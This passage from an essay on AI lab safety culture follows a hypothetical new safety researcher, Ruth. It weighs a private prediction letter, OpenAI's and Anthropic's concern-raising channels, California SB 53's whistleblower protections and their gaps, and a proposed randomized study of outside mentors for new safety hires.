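Guaranteed publication would let outside researchers check Ruth's results and tell her if she had started to play them down. The lab could promise to release every safety finding within, say, 90 days, unless a reviewer outside the product teams decided that releasing it would help people misuse a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing severe risks, makes a similar promise to external reviewers of the company's risk reports, who may publish what they like apart from confidential information. The policy gives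 Anthropic's own researchers no such guarantee. A strong guarantee might backfire, because a manager who expects Ruth to publish whatever she learns has a reason not to invite her to meetings.

The easiest arrangement is a letter that Ruth writes to herself before she starts, much as Carlsmith set out his views before joining Anthropic. She could include a specific prediction: "I expect a bad test result to delay at least one of the next three releases. If none is delayed, I'll conclude that the tests don't affect the dates." A general statement that labs move too fast wouldn't help much, because she could later reinterpret it.

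She would reread the letter after six months and again after a year. If she had changed her mind, she could ask whether she had learned a fact or just got used to the place. Perhaps the engineers had shown her that the worst results came from a broken test, which would be a good reason to worry less. If she couldn't name a reason, she might want to talk to someone outside the team.

There is no direct evidence that this works on newcomers, but it takes only an hour or two. She should probably keep the letter private, or give a copy only to a friend, since it is embarrassing to abandon a position that everyone has read.

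### What the labs promise

In January 2026, OpenAI revised its rules for employees who raise concerns. The whistleblower group AIWI called the result the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally discuss safety concerns with the people they work with. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous line that team manages. Compliance consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI prohibits retaliation and says staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

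This channel would suit Ruth better if she found a dangerous fault and her manager ignored it than if she thought the company released models too fast. OpenAI says the aim is to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision, and OpenAI tells staff in the policy that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is reasonable, since a company can't reopen a decision every time someone objects, but it means Ruth could use the channel correctly and change nothing.

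Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a similar limit. Staff can report anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer, and the board gets quarterly updates. AIWI noted that an earlier version wasn't a complete whistleblowing policy because it covered only breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic has also described a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, which seems a more natural place to question a decision that breaks no rule.

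Both companies backed away from non-disparagement terms in 2024. Anthropic now promises not to impose any that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It also says that anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause may reveal that it exists.

Another of Anthropic's commitments could help people form a disagreement in the first place. The company says it will share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It also asks for internal criticism of the reports and sends it to the board. Ruth could learn how worried the company is from a report instead of relying on the engineer at the next desk. She would still have to find time to read it and notice what was wrong.

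### What California protects

California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, bars retaliation against employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report serious dangers from AI. This group probably includes Ruth. She is protected if she reasonably believes that her employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and she reports it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

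Ruth's general view that the labs move too fast doesn't meet that standard. But she is also protected if she reports that the lab has broken the law, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the lab promised in its framework to run a certain test before each release and skips it to save time, she has something specific to report. Knowing the framework well could help her turn part of her complaint about the pace into a protected report.

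Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If Ruth sued over retaliation and showed that her report had contributed to it, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

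The bill's whistleblower protections have large gaps, though. California State Assembly analysts noted that legislators had removed contractors from them, so an Anthropic fellow, whom the company doesn't officially employ, is probably not covered. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which would hardly deter a large lab, though a lawsuit might cost it more.

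The law also wouldn't usually protect Ruth if she took her concerns to a journalist or a private safety organization. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to expand the federal proposals before it.

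One part of SB 53 affects onboarding by requiring labs to tell covered employees about their rights. One way to comply includes giving every new covered employee a notice. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies lists yearly reminders about whistleblower protection as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A newcomer can learn from such a notice where to take a concern, but she still needs colleagues, information and time that allow her to form one.

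### A test with new hires

Labs could test whether an outside mentor helps new safety researchers keep their independent judgment. Several labs would place new safety hires on model-building teams as usual, then randomly assign each one a main mentor from inside or outside the team. All the hires could still ask the engineers for practical help. An independent university group would survey them when they started, after six months and after a year, and the labs would never see an individual's answers.

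The researchers would need to keep several things apart:

- **Role orientation.** Separate questions would cover changes to the job's methods and changes to its purpose. On the first day, when nobody has changed anything yet, the questions would ask what people did in their last job and what they intend to do in this one.
- **Challenge to strategy.** Hires would say what they privately think of the company's direction and pace, and how often they have recently questioned either with someone who could act on it.
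- **Costs.** The researchers would record how soon each hire produced a result that the engineers used, and how often the team included the hire in important meetings.

They would also ask mentors beforehand how often they object, to separate the effect of a mentor's skepticism from the effect of the mentor's position. They would keep surveying people who quit.

The first survey makes the study more precise, because it accounts for some of the differences between people that existed before they had a mentor. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly this many people, where *r* is the correlation between answers on the first day and a year later:

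`n = 2 × (1 − r²) × (2.8 / d)²`

If *r* is .60, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 40 people in each group, or 63 without the first survey. Detecting a quarter of a standard deviation requires about 161, or 251 without the first survey. Three or four labs might manage the smaller study within a year or two, but probably not the larger one.

If the hires with outside mentors changed more of their methods but were no more likely to question the pace, the mentors would have made them more inventive but not more critical of the strategy. If those hires disagreed more in private but voiced it no more often, the labs should look next at their managers and reporting channels. If the two groups gave the same answers, the researchers should check how much time the hires spent with their mentors, because an hour a week may have little influence compared with 40 hours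 with the engineers.
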